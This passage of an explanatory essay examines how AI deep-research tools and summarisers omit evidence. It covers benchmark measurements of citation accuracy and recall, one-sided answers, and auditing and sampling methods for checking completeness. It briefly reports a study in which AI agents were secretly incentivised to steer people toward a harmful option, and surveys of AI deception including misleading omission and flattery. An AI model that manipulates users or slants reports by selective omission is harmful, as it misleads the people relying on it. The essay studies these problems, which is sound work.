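A real committee would probably fall somewhere in between, with some members following the report and others relying on what they already know. Suppose the report and each independent member are right 65% of the time, and none of their errors are related:

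| Members who follow the report | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 or more | 65% |

Most of the benefit of having a committee is lost once four of the nine members follow the report, and all of it is lost once five do, because they can outvote everyone else. This can happen even if the members are careful, since each may have good reason to trust a well-cited report over her own impressions.

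Having nine people check the citations helps catch errors in them, but it doesn't restore the benefit. Suppose one citation misstates its source, and each member who checks it has an even chance of noticing. A single checker finds the error half the time, and nine independent checkers find it 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.5⁹). But checking citations can't reveal a missing study of bus costs, however many members do it, so all nine can verify every line and still make the same mistake because of what the report leaves out.

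Checking might even reduce the committee's accuracy. Suppose four members follow the report and five rely on their own knowledge of the district, which gives a 69% chance of a correct majority. If one of the five checks the citations, finds them all accurate and decides to follow the report instead, the chance falls to 65%. She is as likely to be right as before, but she now makes the same mistakes as the other four who follow the report. No experiment described here tests whether checking makes people switch in this way. For the same reason, it could help to consult several AI systems, provided that they don't all leave out the same things.

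### When the AI summarises the group

Both facilitators also summarised what members had said, and a summary can omit points too. This matters more when the group is too large for everyone to read every contribution, as in a public consultation on school hours.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a large test of such summaries. The researchers asked ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and 300 people in the United States wrote an answer to each. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one question, read an AI summary of the original answers and rated it on several qualities, including how well it represented their view. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to act as an automatic judge, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

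The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The order in which the models received the opinions also affected the results. A short summary inevitably loses some minority views, and a balanced one would give a small minority less space than a large majority. But if one parent in ten explains that a later school start would leave a younger child alone in the morning, and the summary omits this, the school board could conclude that nobody had raised a serious objection.

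The researchers could look for omissions in this test because they had all 3,000 opinions, which a board member who receives only the summary would not have. She might ask a second AI system whether the summary is fair, but general-purpose models were poor judges of fairness. When they were given the same summaries and opinions as the human raters, their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human scores. The small model trained on human ratings did better, at about 0.48, but that is still a fairly weak correlation.

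*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) treats the loss of minority views as a fairness problem for any government that uses AI to summarize thousands of contributions. It recommends that developers judge such systems by the quality of the deliberation they support, not by user satisfaction. A satisfied majority would be a poor guide because the people with most reason to complain are those whose views the summary left out.

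### A claim that still rests on inference

It is hard to find an experiment in which an AI system selects accurate evidence for a group and researchers then measure what the group decides. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) comes close in one respect, because it gave AI agents a hidden incentive to steer people towards a harmful option on a list of four. But the participants chose alone, and the agents were not limited to accurate evidence. In the hidden profile experiments, groups decided together, but the researchers distributed the facts and the AI facilitators had none of their own to select. The test of opinion summaries measured what the models left out, but no group was asked to act on the summaries.

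The claim that selected evidence can steer a group is therefore an inference from these related experiments and those on individual readers. The inference is fairly good for a group whose members know little beyond the report. Stasser and Titus found that discussion tends to strengthen whatever the members' evidence already favours, and nothing in their results suggests an exception for people who have all read the same selection. The inference is weaker for a committee of bus drivers, teachers and parents, who could supply much of what the tool left out if they thought to mention it.

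A small change to the original experiment would test both cases. Researchers could give all four members of each group the same AI-written description of the candidates, which would be accurate but leave out six of A's eight positive attributes. In half of the groups, one member would also learn the missing six from another source. If those groups chose A much more often than the rest, one member who knew the missing attributes would be enough to protect a group from a selective report.

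## Measurements of what AI research reports leave out

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to withhold from readers. AI research tools in ordinary use also leave things out, and since 2025 several groups have measured how much. Most of their tests concern deep research agents, which search the web many times to answer one question and then write a long report with citations.

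### Two scores for one report

Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that their sources support. Researchers measure it by splitting a report into claims and checking each one against its source, often with a language model as the judge. Recall is the share of relevant items in the pool that the report includes. To measure recall, researchers need a list of the pool, called a reference set, so they can count how many of its items appear in the report.

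The first score is a fraction of what is in the report and the second is a fraction of what is in the pool, so a report can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the school committee gets a second report, longer and more careless than the first. It cites eighteen of the twenty findings and misstates six of them.

| Report | Findings cited | Cited accurately | Citation accuracy | Recall |
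|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 6 | 6 | 6/6 = 100% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Long and careless | 18 | 12 | 12/18 = 67% | 18/20 = 90% |

Here, a study counts toward recall if the report cites it at all, even wrongly. Benchmarks that match lists of titles use the same rule. They often also measure precision, the share of a report's sources that appear in the reference set.

The term "citation recall", which is standard among developers, can mislead. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of claims that their cited sources support, which is the same measure as citation accuracy. A vendor could truthfully advertise high citation recall for a tool that misses most of the evidence.

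### One agent on three tests

Three benchmarks have tested OpenAI's Deep Research in a version built on the company's o3 model. Their results for it differ widely.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *ReportBench* from 100 published survey papers, which review the research on a topic. For each survey, a language model wrote a question that the survey would answer. AI agents wrote reports on these questions in July 2025 and were told not to cite the survey itself. The reference set for each report was the survey's bibliography, which had 153 references on average.

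In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave each system the abstracts of 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025 and asked it to write the related work section for each. Their reference set contained only the references from the human-written sections that a language model had labelled important.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, gave seven agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. For each topic, they asked for a structured list of papers and compared it with the papers in the survey's own classification of the field, about 53 per survey. The tests took place in November and December 2025.

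| Benchmark | Reference set | Citation accuracy of OpenAI's agent | Its recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReportBench | Whole bibliography | 79% | 3.3% |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Important references only | 40% | 18.7% |
| TaxoBench | Papers in the survey's classification | not measured | 20.9% |

The agent's recall was about six times as high on TaxoBench as on ReportBench. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. In ReportBench, the agent cited about ten sources per report, so its recall could not have passed about 6.5% (9.89/153) even if every source had been in the reference set. In TaxoBench, the task was to list papers, and the agent supplied 35. A recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how many sources the agent supplied and how many were in the reference set.

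The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable either. *ReportBench* compares each cited statement with the passage in the source that best supports it. *DeepScholar-Bench* counts a citation as accurate if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence. Still, both tests show that accuracy can be high when recall is low. In ReportBench, Google's Gemini Deep Research cited three times as many sources as OpenAI's agent, and 73% of Gemini's cited statements matched their sources, but its recall was only 3.6%.

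The contrast is clearest in DeepScholar-Bench, where the systems did the same task with the same reference sets. One version of Patel and colleagues' own research pipeline, which used GPT-4.1 and Claude, had the most accurate citations of all the systems (94%) but found 15.2% of the important references. OpenAI's agent found the largest share of the important references in the main comparison (18.7%), but its citations were less than half as accurate. A committee that chose between the two by checking citations would reasonably pick the pipeline, and would still get a report that omits most of the important references.

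### Newer agents and longer lists

The other agents in TaxoBench did worse than OpenAI's. Gemini found 15.2% of the expert-cited papers and Grok 12.8%, while Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each found less than 7%. Some of these scores are unfairly low. The prompt for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao excluded papers not on the preprint server arXiv. Gemini's prompt described every topic as language model alignment because of a template error. OpenAI's figure may be too high, since its agent averaged 17.8% when Zhang and colleagues ran the test three times.

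They later repeated the test with three newer models that had access to web search:

| Agent | Papers listed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3), first test | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max listed about 136 more papers per topic than the o3 agent but found only roughly two more of the 53 that the experts cited. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, which were given a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title, were told not to copy existing surveys, and scored zero for any failed run. Still, there is no sign here that newer models came close to solving the problem, and the precision column shows that a smaller share of the papers on the longer lists were ones the experts cited. A committee that received 171 sources,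 of which about 14 were on the experts' list, would need someone to do the tool's job of picking out the ones that mattered.

Recall figures for models released since then are hard to find. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests 16 deep research agents and, unlike the nine benchmarks it compares itself with, makes coverage its main target. It scores breadth (how many of the major research directions a report covers) separately from depth (how far the report follows each one). The agents' rankings on the two scores differed substantially. A broad but shallow report for the school committee would mention sleep, attendance and buses with a single study for each, so a parent would not notice a missing topic.

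### Errors that a program can catch

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited on one set of research questions. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The two deep research agents cited the most sources, but 10.7% of their combined addresses appeared to be invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with web search.

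Rao and colleagues then wrote an 83-line checking tool and let three models use it on their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim, so the tool automates only the first step of checking an item.

If tools like this one spread, AI reports will contain fewer of the errors that readers now use as warning signs. A committee member who finds two dead links in a report becomes suspicious of all of it. If the links are repaired, she will probably trust the report more, even though it still omits the same information.

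### Found but not reported

Poor search explains only part of the low recall. When Patel and colleagues gave their pipeline all the important references at the start, its coverage of the key facts in the human-written section rose from 31% to 53%. It still left out nearly half of those facts, though its citations were about as accurate as before, at 94%.

Some of the missing facts may have come from references that the pipeline did not receive because the language model had not labelled them important. The pipeline also had to keep the report to a reasonable length. Still, much of the omission seems to happen after the search, when the system selects what to include. A group could therefore get the complete search it asked for and still receive a selective report.

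Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source research agents in which one component condenses web pages, another writes notes from the condensed text, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the notes into a report. They traced errors by checking sentences that a component wrote against the material it received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. This method is good at finding claims that a component added or distorted, but it can't detect findings that a component dropped, because it only checks sentences in the output.

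An outsider with a log of everything an agent retrieved could tell whether the agent failed to find evidence or found it and left it out, but developers often do not publish such records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

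### Whether an expert's bibliography is a fair yardstick

All three benchmarks treat a list made by human experts as the pool, or as the important part of it. But an expert's bibliography is selective too, because authors cite the papers they know, their colleagues' work and whatever their reviewers asked for. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a human-written section provides only one reasonable set of references and that others might be just as good.

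An agent that misses 79% of one expert's citations may therefore be doing better than it seems. A useful comparison would be how many of the same papers a second expert found by searching the topic without seeing the first expert's list. The agents' 21% would be very poor if the second expert found 90%, but respectable if she found 35%. TaxoBench has no such figure, because its human annotators sorted papers they were given rather than searching for them. In DeepScholar-Bench, the human-written sections score 100% by definition, because they are the reference for scoring.

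A missing paper may also make no difference to what a reader concludes. Li and colleagues argue that recall should be a secondary signal in their benchmark because many of a survey's 153 references support the same or overlapping statements. If four studies found that pupils slept longer by about the same amount, a report that cites two of them presents less evidence for that finding but still covers it.

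Counting only important references is meant to deal with this, and it partly does. Patel and colleagues define an unimportant reference as one that an author could omit or replace. Human raters put about half of the references in a sample in that class, so recall measured against a whole bibliography probably exaggerates the harm. But the language model that labelled the references agreed with the raters only 66% of the time, and it missed about half of the references they considered important. The systems could also search only arXiv, which holds about 63% of the references in the human-written sections. That restriction can't explain most of the shortfall, because the pipeline's recall was only 16% when it used a general web search service instead.

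Facts may be a better unit than papers for measuring omissions, since a reader needs the finding more than any particular source for it. In DeepScholar-Bench, OpenAI's agent cited about 19% of the important references but covered 39% of the key facts, presumably because it found some of the facts in other papers. Counting papers therefore overstates how much is missing. But 39% was the highest key-fact score of any system in the main comparison, so even the best system left out most of what the human authors had thought essential.

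A biased reference list is harder to correct for than an overlong one. Suppose a researcher tests the committee's tool against a review by an advocate of later starts, who cites the eight favourable findings and none of the others. The tool included six of those eight, so its recall would be 75%, compared with 30% against the real pool. A tool that copied the advocate's list exactly would score 100% while repeating the advocate's bias.

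A school committee can learn only a limited amount from these tests. The reference sets in TaxoBench come from surveys of language model research, and those in DeepScholar-Bench come from computer science papers. Much of that literature is free to read online, which should make it easier to search than bus contracts and local attendance records. The human authors were also summarising a field rather than weighing a decision. Papers missing from a survey of methods for training language models usually can't be sorted into favourable and unfavourable, because there is no proposal, such as a later school start, for them to support or oppose.

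### Which side the missing items favour

Recall depends on how many findings a report includes, regardless of which ones. The committee's report has a recall of 30%, but so would a report that cited two favourable findings and four unfavourable ones, which is close to the proportions in the pool. A researcher can tell the two reports apart by calculating recall separately for favourable and unfavourable findings. The committee's report includes six of the eight favourable findings (75%) and none of the twelve unfavourable ones. The other report includes two of the eight favourable findings (25%) and four of the twelve unfavourable ones (33%).

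Once she has the pool, she can also check whether chance could explain the gap. If a tool drew six of the twenty findings at random, the probability that all six would be favourable is C(8, 6)/C(20, 6) = 28/38,760, or about 1 in 1,400. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't show whether the cause was a vendor's instruction, training that favoured tidy answers or a search engine that returned mostly journal articles.

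Low recall can mislead a group even when the selection is unbiased. In a random draw of six findings from this pool, favourable findings would outnumber unfavourable ones about 14% of the time and equal them about 32%. Only 55% of such reports would lean unfavourable, as the pool does. These accidental errors differ between reports, so a second independent search has a fair chance of exposing them, whereas a tool with a consistent slant would repeat the error.

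Published figures on how much of the relevant evidence from each side deep research reports include are hard to find. The test of opinion summaries described earlier could compare sides because the researchers had all the original answers, and it showed that minority views were under-represented. *DeepTRACE* (2025) instead put debate questions to AI search engines and deep research agents and counted how many answers were one-sided. Among the deep research agents, the share ranged from 54.7% to 94.8%.

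Longer answers were not necessarily more even-handed. Of the ordinary search tools in the same audit, Perplexity wrote the longest answers, averaging 18.8 statements, but gave a one-sided answer to more than 83% of the debate questions. More than 90% of its answers were very confident.

A count of one-sided answers can't by itself show how many are slanted, because the evidence may be one-sided too. If nineteen of twenty good studies point the same way, a fair summary will look lopsided, and giving each side equal space would be misleading. To find the slanted answers, someone would have to compare each one with the evidence available on its question.

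Asking the same question with opposite slants can reveal some omissions even when nobody knows what is in the full pool of evidence. The committee could ask its tool why a later start is good for pupils, then why it is bad for them. The evidence pool is the same both times, so if the tool returns six favourable findings to the first question and six unfavourable ones to the second, at least one report must misrepresent the pool. *DeepTRACE* includes an example in which GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to both the pro and con framings of a debate.

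If a committee chairman who already favours a policy asks the tool for the benefits of that policy, and the tool follows his wording, the report will repeat his opinion with citations. He can hardly complain, because the tool answered his question, but the other members may see only the report. This kind of slant has no fixed direction, so it would tend to cancel out in an average over many users and could go unnoticed in a test that looked only for a general lean to one side.

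### Why so few tests look for omissions

*From Hallucination to Scheming*, the April 2026 classification of AI deception, surveys 50 benchmarks. All 50 test fabrication, and nine (18%) test omission. Only three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none makes them its main focus. WOLF tests misdirection among other behaviours, ELEPHANT covers flattery that affirms a user's framing of a situation, and PersuSafety covers unethical persuasion strategies. None of these behaviours is much like reporting six findings accurately and leaving out fourteen others.

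The survey explains that a test for omission has to specify what the model should have said, while a test for fabrication needs only the answer and something to check it against. For true but misleading statements, the tester also has to judge what a reader would infer. The survey recommends that designers of factual benchmarks consider adding a version that tests whether the model reports all the relevant facts. ReportBench, DeepScholar-Bench and TaxoBench take their specifications from documents that experts had already written for another purpose. No such document is likely to exist for a new question about one school district.

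Asking a language model to judge whether a report is complete may not fill this gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs of AI judge on sound clinical notes and on copies that contained an error or lacked a fact. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the copy had added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. The design that scored 0.63 asked explicitly about completeness and combined eight judgments.

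That judge scored somewhat higher when the missing fact was critical (0.68) or completely absent (0.69), but only 0.53 when the note still contained a restatement of the fact. A judge of this kind might detect that the committee's report never mentions buses, but it would probably be less likely to detect the omission in a report that cites one attendance study and leaves out three.

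## What it costs to check completeness

Since AI judges often fail to notice what a report lacks, somebody has to look for the missing evidence. The last part of the claim is that this takes about as much work as producing the report did. Whether that is true depends on how many items are missing, how many other documents they are mixed in with, and whether anyone already keeps a list that includes them.

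### The price of each check

The time needed to check cited items grows in proportion to their number, however much other evidence exists. If the school committee spends fifteen minutes on each of its six citations, it finishes in an hour and a half.

To find the fourteen findings that the report omits, a member has to look through everything a search returns, most of which will be irrelevant. *Modular literature review*, which describes a way of reviewing research for health policy, reports that about 1% of its search results were relevant. Researchers often express this as the "number needed to read", which *LOCATE*, a study of ways to keep reviews up to date, defines as the number of records someone must screen to find one study that belongs. At 1%, that number is 100, so the committee's twenty findings would lie among about 2,000 records, which we can call the screening pool.

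Let M be the size of the screening pool, s the time needed to judge whether a record is relevant, R the number of relevant findings and a the time needed to read one closely. The original work takes M × s + R × a. A full completeness check skips only the k findings already in the report, so it takes (M − k) × s + (R − k) × a. With one minute per record and fifteen minutes per finding, the committee's costs are:

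| Task | Minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check the six citations | 6 × 15 = 90 | 1.5 |
| Find and read everything the report omits | 1,994 × 1 + 14 × 15 = 2,204 | 36.7 |
| Do the whole search again | 2,000 × 1 + 20 × 15 = 2,300 | 38.3 |

The full check takes 96% as long as regeneration and about 24 times as long as the item checks. Screening takes up most of that time, so the full check would still take 87% as long as regeneration if the report had cited eighteen of the twenty findings. The model leaves out the time to devise the search, which both tasks need, and the time to write the report, which only the original work needs.

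A member who only wants to show that the report is incomplete can stop at the first omission. If she screens the records in random order, she will reach the first of the fourteen missing findings after about 133 records on average, which takes a little over two hours. If only one finding were missing, the average would be about 1,000 records.

One omission doesn't show that the report is slanted, so she also needs to know which side the omitted findings favour. Suppose the first five she finds all count against the later start. The chance of this is 40% with the committee's report, but only 3% with a report that cites two favourable findings and four unfavourable ones. She would reach her fifth omission after about 665 records on average, which is a third of the screening. This is far more work than checking citations, but far less than repeating the search.

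### Drawing from the unreported documents

Sampling saves more work when the pool is larger. Suppose a tool leaves 10,000 documents out of its report and 50 of them are important. Each random draw has a 0.5% chance of picking an important one, so the chance that n draws all miss is about 0.995ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 598 draws. A checker who never draws the same document twice needs slightly fewer, about 580.

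Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give a general formula. If a pool of N documents has m important ones, then N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) draws are enough to find at least one with 95% probability. For a pool of 10,000, this gives:

| Important documents missing | Draws needed (about) | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 0.6% |
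| 50 | 580 | 6% |
| 10 | 2,590 | 26% |
| 2 | 7,760 | 78% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

When there are many omissions, the number of draws needed depends on their share of the pool and barely on the pool's size. About 600 draws would also be enough for 500 important documents among 100,000, although repeating the search would take ten times as long as before. The claim that checking takes as much work as regeneration is therefore wrong for widespread slant, and the error grows with the size of the pool.

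The claim is almost exactly right for a single decisive document. Someone who reads 9,000 of the 10,000 documents, drawn at random, still has a 10% chance of missing it.

A cleverer procedure can't avoid this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit for any procedure that always passes a pool with nothing missing and wrongly passes a pool with m or more missing items at most 5% of the time. When nothing is missing, such a procedure must read an average of at least 0.95 × N/m of the pool's N documents. In a pool of 10,000, the limit for detecting one missing item is 9,500 documents, the same as for simple sampling. For fifty missing items, the limit is 190, while simple sampling takes 580, which leaves some room for improvement. The limit holds even if the checker chooses each document based on what she has already read, and even if she has checked every item in the report.

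The proof covers a guarantee that holds wherever the missing documents are. A parent who suspects that the report neglects buses can check the documents about buses first and may find the decisive contract in ten minutes. If she finds nothing, she has ruled out only the places where she looked.

The same paper gives a larger example, in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and discards the other 70,000. If a random sample of 300 discarded sentences has no relevant ones, the checker can state with 97.5% confidence that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. One relevant sentence in the sample raises that limit to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668. Suppose she finds none, then samples 500 of the selected sentences and finds that 100 are relevant. After reading 800 of the 100,000 sentences, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the filter's recall is at least 85%.

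A checker can't use the same sample to find gaps and then to certify the repaired report. If the 300 sentences reveal a problem and the developer changes the filter to fix it, the new filter will do well on those 300 partly because the developer has seen them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a fresh sample, so each round of repair adds more checking.

They also assume that the checker recognises every relevant document she reads, which people don't reliably do. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites studies in which a second competent team accepted no more than about 70% of the documents that the first team had labelled relevant. If a checker recognises an important document 70% of the time, she needs about 830 draws instead of 580 when fifty are missing. When one is missing, she could read all 10,000 and still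 have only a 70% chance of spotting it.

Sampling also needs a list to draw from, and there is no obvious limit to what counts as evidence about school hours. It includes published studies, the district's contracts and what a café owner knows about the pupils who work for her after school. The committee could limit the list to whatever a search returns, but then a clean sample would not show whether the search had missed any documents. Members may also disagree about relevance without anyone making a mistake. A member who thinks the district should protect after-school jobs would consider a study of teenagers' wages relevant, while one who thinks jobs are not the district's concern would not.

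### Auditors start from the other end

Financial auditors test whether recorded sales happened by picking entries from the company's books and tracing each one to an invoice or delivery note, which works like an item check. To find sales that the company failed to record, they pick delivery notes and look for each one in the books.

*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), states that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and must sample from a source that includes the omissions. To find unrecorded debts, for example, the auditor can sample the payments a company makes after its financial year ends. If the company pays in January for goods it received in December, the auditor checks whether the December accounts include that debt.

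Professional auditors still test for completeness in the wrong direction. The *Audit Monitoring Review* from ACCA, an international accountancy body, lists picking sales from ledger reports as a common fault. It suggests starting from sales orders or till rolls, the paper records that cash registers print.

An auditor can check completeness by tracing fifty delivery notes to the books, which takes about as much work as checking items by tracing fifty entries to delivery notes. Neither check requires redoing the company's accounts. Completeness is no harder to check here because warehouse staff have already made a second list. They write delivery notes to keep track of goods, whatever the accountants later choose to record.

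The auditor can also estimate the total error from the sample. In the PCAOB's example, fifty items from a set of 1,000 contain $3,000 of overstatements, so she projects $60,000 for the whole set. But if a single item could be large enough to distort the accounts, the standard requires her to examine it individually. This deals with the rare, decisive item as long as she can tell from the list which items are large, but it doesn't help with a sale that left no delivery note.

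The school committee might have a list of this kind. If the district considered a later start six years ago, the minutes of its public meetings would record the objections that residents raised. A member could look for each objection in the AI tool's report. Checking fifteen objections at two minutes each would take half an hour, and she would soon notice that the report omits buses. The minutes would not include recent research, so she would need another source for that.

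### Testing the discard pile

Lawyers often have a complete list of documents but no second list to check their selection against. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, which can mean searching a million emails. Lawyers use software to rank the documents by likely relevance, then read those near the top and discard the rest unread.

People can badly overestimate how complete a search is. In a 1985 study recounted by Grossman and Cormack, Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Over 51 requests, they had found 20% on average, although 79% of what they retrieved was relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that when most of the documents found are relevant, people often wrongly assume that few are missing. A committee could make the same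 mistake after checking six citations and finding them all accurate.

Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In an elusion test, lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the discarded documents. *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, from the software company Relativity, describes a version in which the program draws the sample from unread documents that rank below the cut-off, and reviewers label each sampled document.

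Many lawyers came to treat a sample of about 2,400 documents as standard. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this "odd fixation on the number 2399" to the fact that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If a million documents were discarded, two percentage points is 20,000 documents, possibly more than all the relevant ones the lawyers found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accepts that a sample this size may expose a major failure but denies that it can guarantee success.

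Grossman and Cormack divide the same 2,400 more carefully. Reviewers read 400 documents that the first team labelled relevant, 400 that the team read and rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. The three samples are shuffled together so that the reviewers don't know which pile a document came from. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, the lawyers can be 95% confident that at most 0.23% of the excluded documents are.

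0.23% of a million documents is 2,300. If the lawyers have found 10,000 relevant documents, the software's recall is at least 10,000/12,300, or 81%. If they have found 1,000, it could be as low as 1,000/3,300, or 30%. Low elusion therefore means little until someone compares the number of missed documents with the number found. In an extreme case given by Grossman and Cormack, 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, and a review that finds none of them still has an elusion of only 1%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for specialists, also warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall.

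Too small a sample can also increase the total work of a review. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) considers reviews that continue until a sample shows they have reached a target recall. With a small sample, the lawyers have to go well past the target before they can be confident of having met it, so they read documents that a larger sample would have let them skip.

The test covers 2,400 documents out of a million, or about a quarter of 1% of the collection. Legal practice is therefore good evidence that checking for widespread omission can take much less work than redoing the review, but also that such a check has limits. Grossman and Cormack point out that most of the relevant documents in a typical case may be alike and only marginally important, while a small minority are different and very important. A review that systematically excludes that minority is deficient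 even if its recall is high. They recommend extra keyword searches for unusual documents. These work best when a lawyer can guess what a missing document would look like.

### What two searches miss together

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find every study that meets preset criteria. Sampling the results they rejected can't reveal studies that their search never returned. They can estimate how many they missed using capture-recapture, a method biologists devised to count wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half of her next catch has marks, she has probably marked about half of the fish in the lake.

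The same reasoning works for two searches of the literature. If the first finds n₁ studies, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, Chapman's formula, a standard version of the method, estimates the total as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. Subtracting the n₁ + n₂ − m studies that at least one search found estimates the number that both missed. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses this formula to estimate how many infections went unreported.

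Suppose two people search independently for the committee. The first finds twelve of the twenty findings and the second finds ten, with six in common, so together they have found sixteen. They can estimate the total from these counts without knowing the size of the pool, and the estimate is 13 × 11/7 − 1 ≈ 19.4. That leaves about 3.4 findings that neither person found, compared with the actual four.

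The formula depends on the searches being independent. Now suppose the committee uses two AI tools that both prefer favourable findings. Each reports six of the eight, and five appear in both reports:

| | First search | Second search | In both | Estimated pool | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent people | 12 | 10 | 6 | 19.4 | 3.4 | 4 |
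| Two tools with the same slant | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 13 |

The tools agree so closely that the formula implies they have found almost all the evidence. In effect, it has estimated only the number of favourable findings, because neither tool would ever report the others. A committee would make the same mistake without the formula if it took the tools' agreement as a sign of completeness.

Capture-recapture also takes at least as much work as regeneration, because it needs a second full search. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* used it for the smaller job of estimating how completely its own methods had matched studies to records in PubMed, a medical database.

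Reviewers can also test completeness with less work. *Modular literature review* reports 29 extra searches, run after the main ones, which produced 25 records. Fifteen didn't qualify, two were already in the review, and four were in the reference lists of studies already found. The review would probably have missed the other four, including one that somebody had wrongly rejected after reading its title and abstract. The reviewers also asked a panel of experts what was missing, and every study the experts named was already in the review.

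Another test uses studies that other people have already found. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three standard search filters on 1,456 trials that were in the MEDLINE database and had been included in 105 published reviews. The best filter retrieved 98% of the trials but missed at least one in 19 of the reviews. A committee could similarly check whether its tool's report includes the studies cited in an existing review of school hours. This would take about an hour, but it would repeat any bias in the existing review.

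Doing the whole search again doesn't guarantee completeness either. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that meta-analyses, which statistically combine results from many studies, missed on average at least 10% of the studies they should have included. They also left out 16% of the relevant results from the studies they did use. A careful item checker could find those missing results by reading the cited studies in full, but could not find the missing studies that way.

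### When a second search costs a few dollars

The comparison between checking and regeneration matters less if regeneration is cheap. A person would need about 38 hours to repeat the committee's search. At 1,000 tokens per record, a language model would process two million tokens to cover the 2,000 records. At the prices Forethought assumed for its annotation software, this would cost between 67 cents and perhaps a couple of hundred dollars. Reading the twenty relevant findings in full would add a little. Most school districts could then afford a completeness check even if it cost as much as regeneration.

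People would still have to read what the second search found, and the committee would have to weigh it. If the search turned up all fourteen missing findings, a member would need three and a half hours to read them closely, which is a tenth of the time a full check would otherwise take.

The committee can benefit from the second AI tool without trusting it, because a member can check each omission it reports. If the tool produces a study showing that bus costs rose by a third in a similar district, she can open the study and check it in fifteen minutes. So even a tool from a vendor with the opposite agenda could be useful.

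When the second tool finds nothing, the committee's conclusion depends on how much it trusts that tool. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the first report omits a decisive study. If the second tool would find such a study 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 9% (0.05/0.55). If it would find the study only 25% of the time, the chance falls to about 43% (0.375/0.875). The 25% rate may be closer to current practice, since the newer models in TaxoBench found about a quarter of the papers that experts had cited. That test covered typical papers, though, and a decisive study may be easier to find.

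Running more tools helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each tool has a 70% chance of missing any given finding. If their misses are independent, the chance that ten tools all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose that 40% of findings are out of every tool's reach, perhaps because they are in the district's filing cabinets, and that each tool independently misses half of the rest. Each tool still misses 70% overall, but the chance that all ten miss a given finding is about 40%, and an eleventh tool would barely reduce it.

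Human reviewers can also share gaps. *Assessment of Duplicate Evidence in Systematic Reviews of Imaging Findings of Children* found 25 systematic reviews on one question about Covid-19. A fresh search found eleven eligible studies that none of them had identified. Timing probably explains much of this gap. The most recent of the reviews with the largest number of studies was missing nineteen. Fifteen of those came out after its search, and its authors probably overlooked the other four. But comparing the 25 reviews with one another could not have revealed any of the eleven.

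Two AI tools may miss the same evidence for more reasons than two separate research teams would. The tools may run on the same language model or use the same search engine, and even different developers may train their models on similar text and reward them for the same kind of tidy answer. Published measurements of how often different research tools omit the same evidence are hard to find. Without them, a committee can't tell whether a second report that agrees with the first confirms it or leaves out the same evidence.

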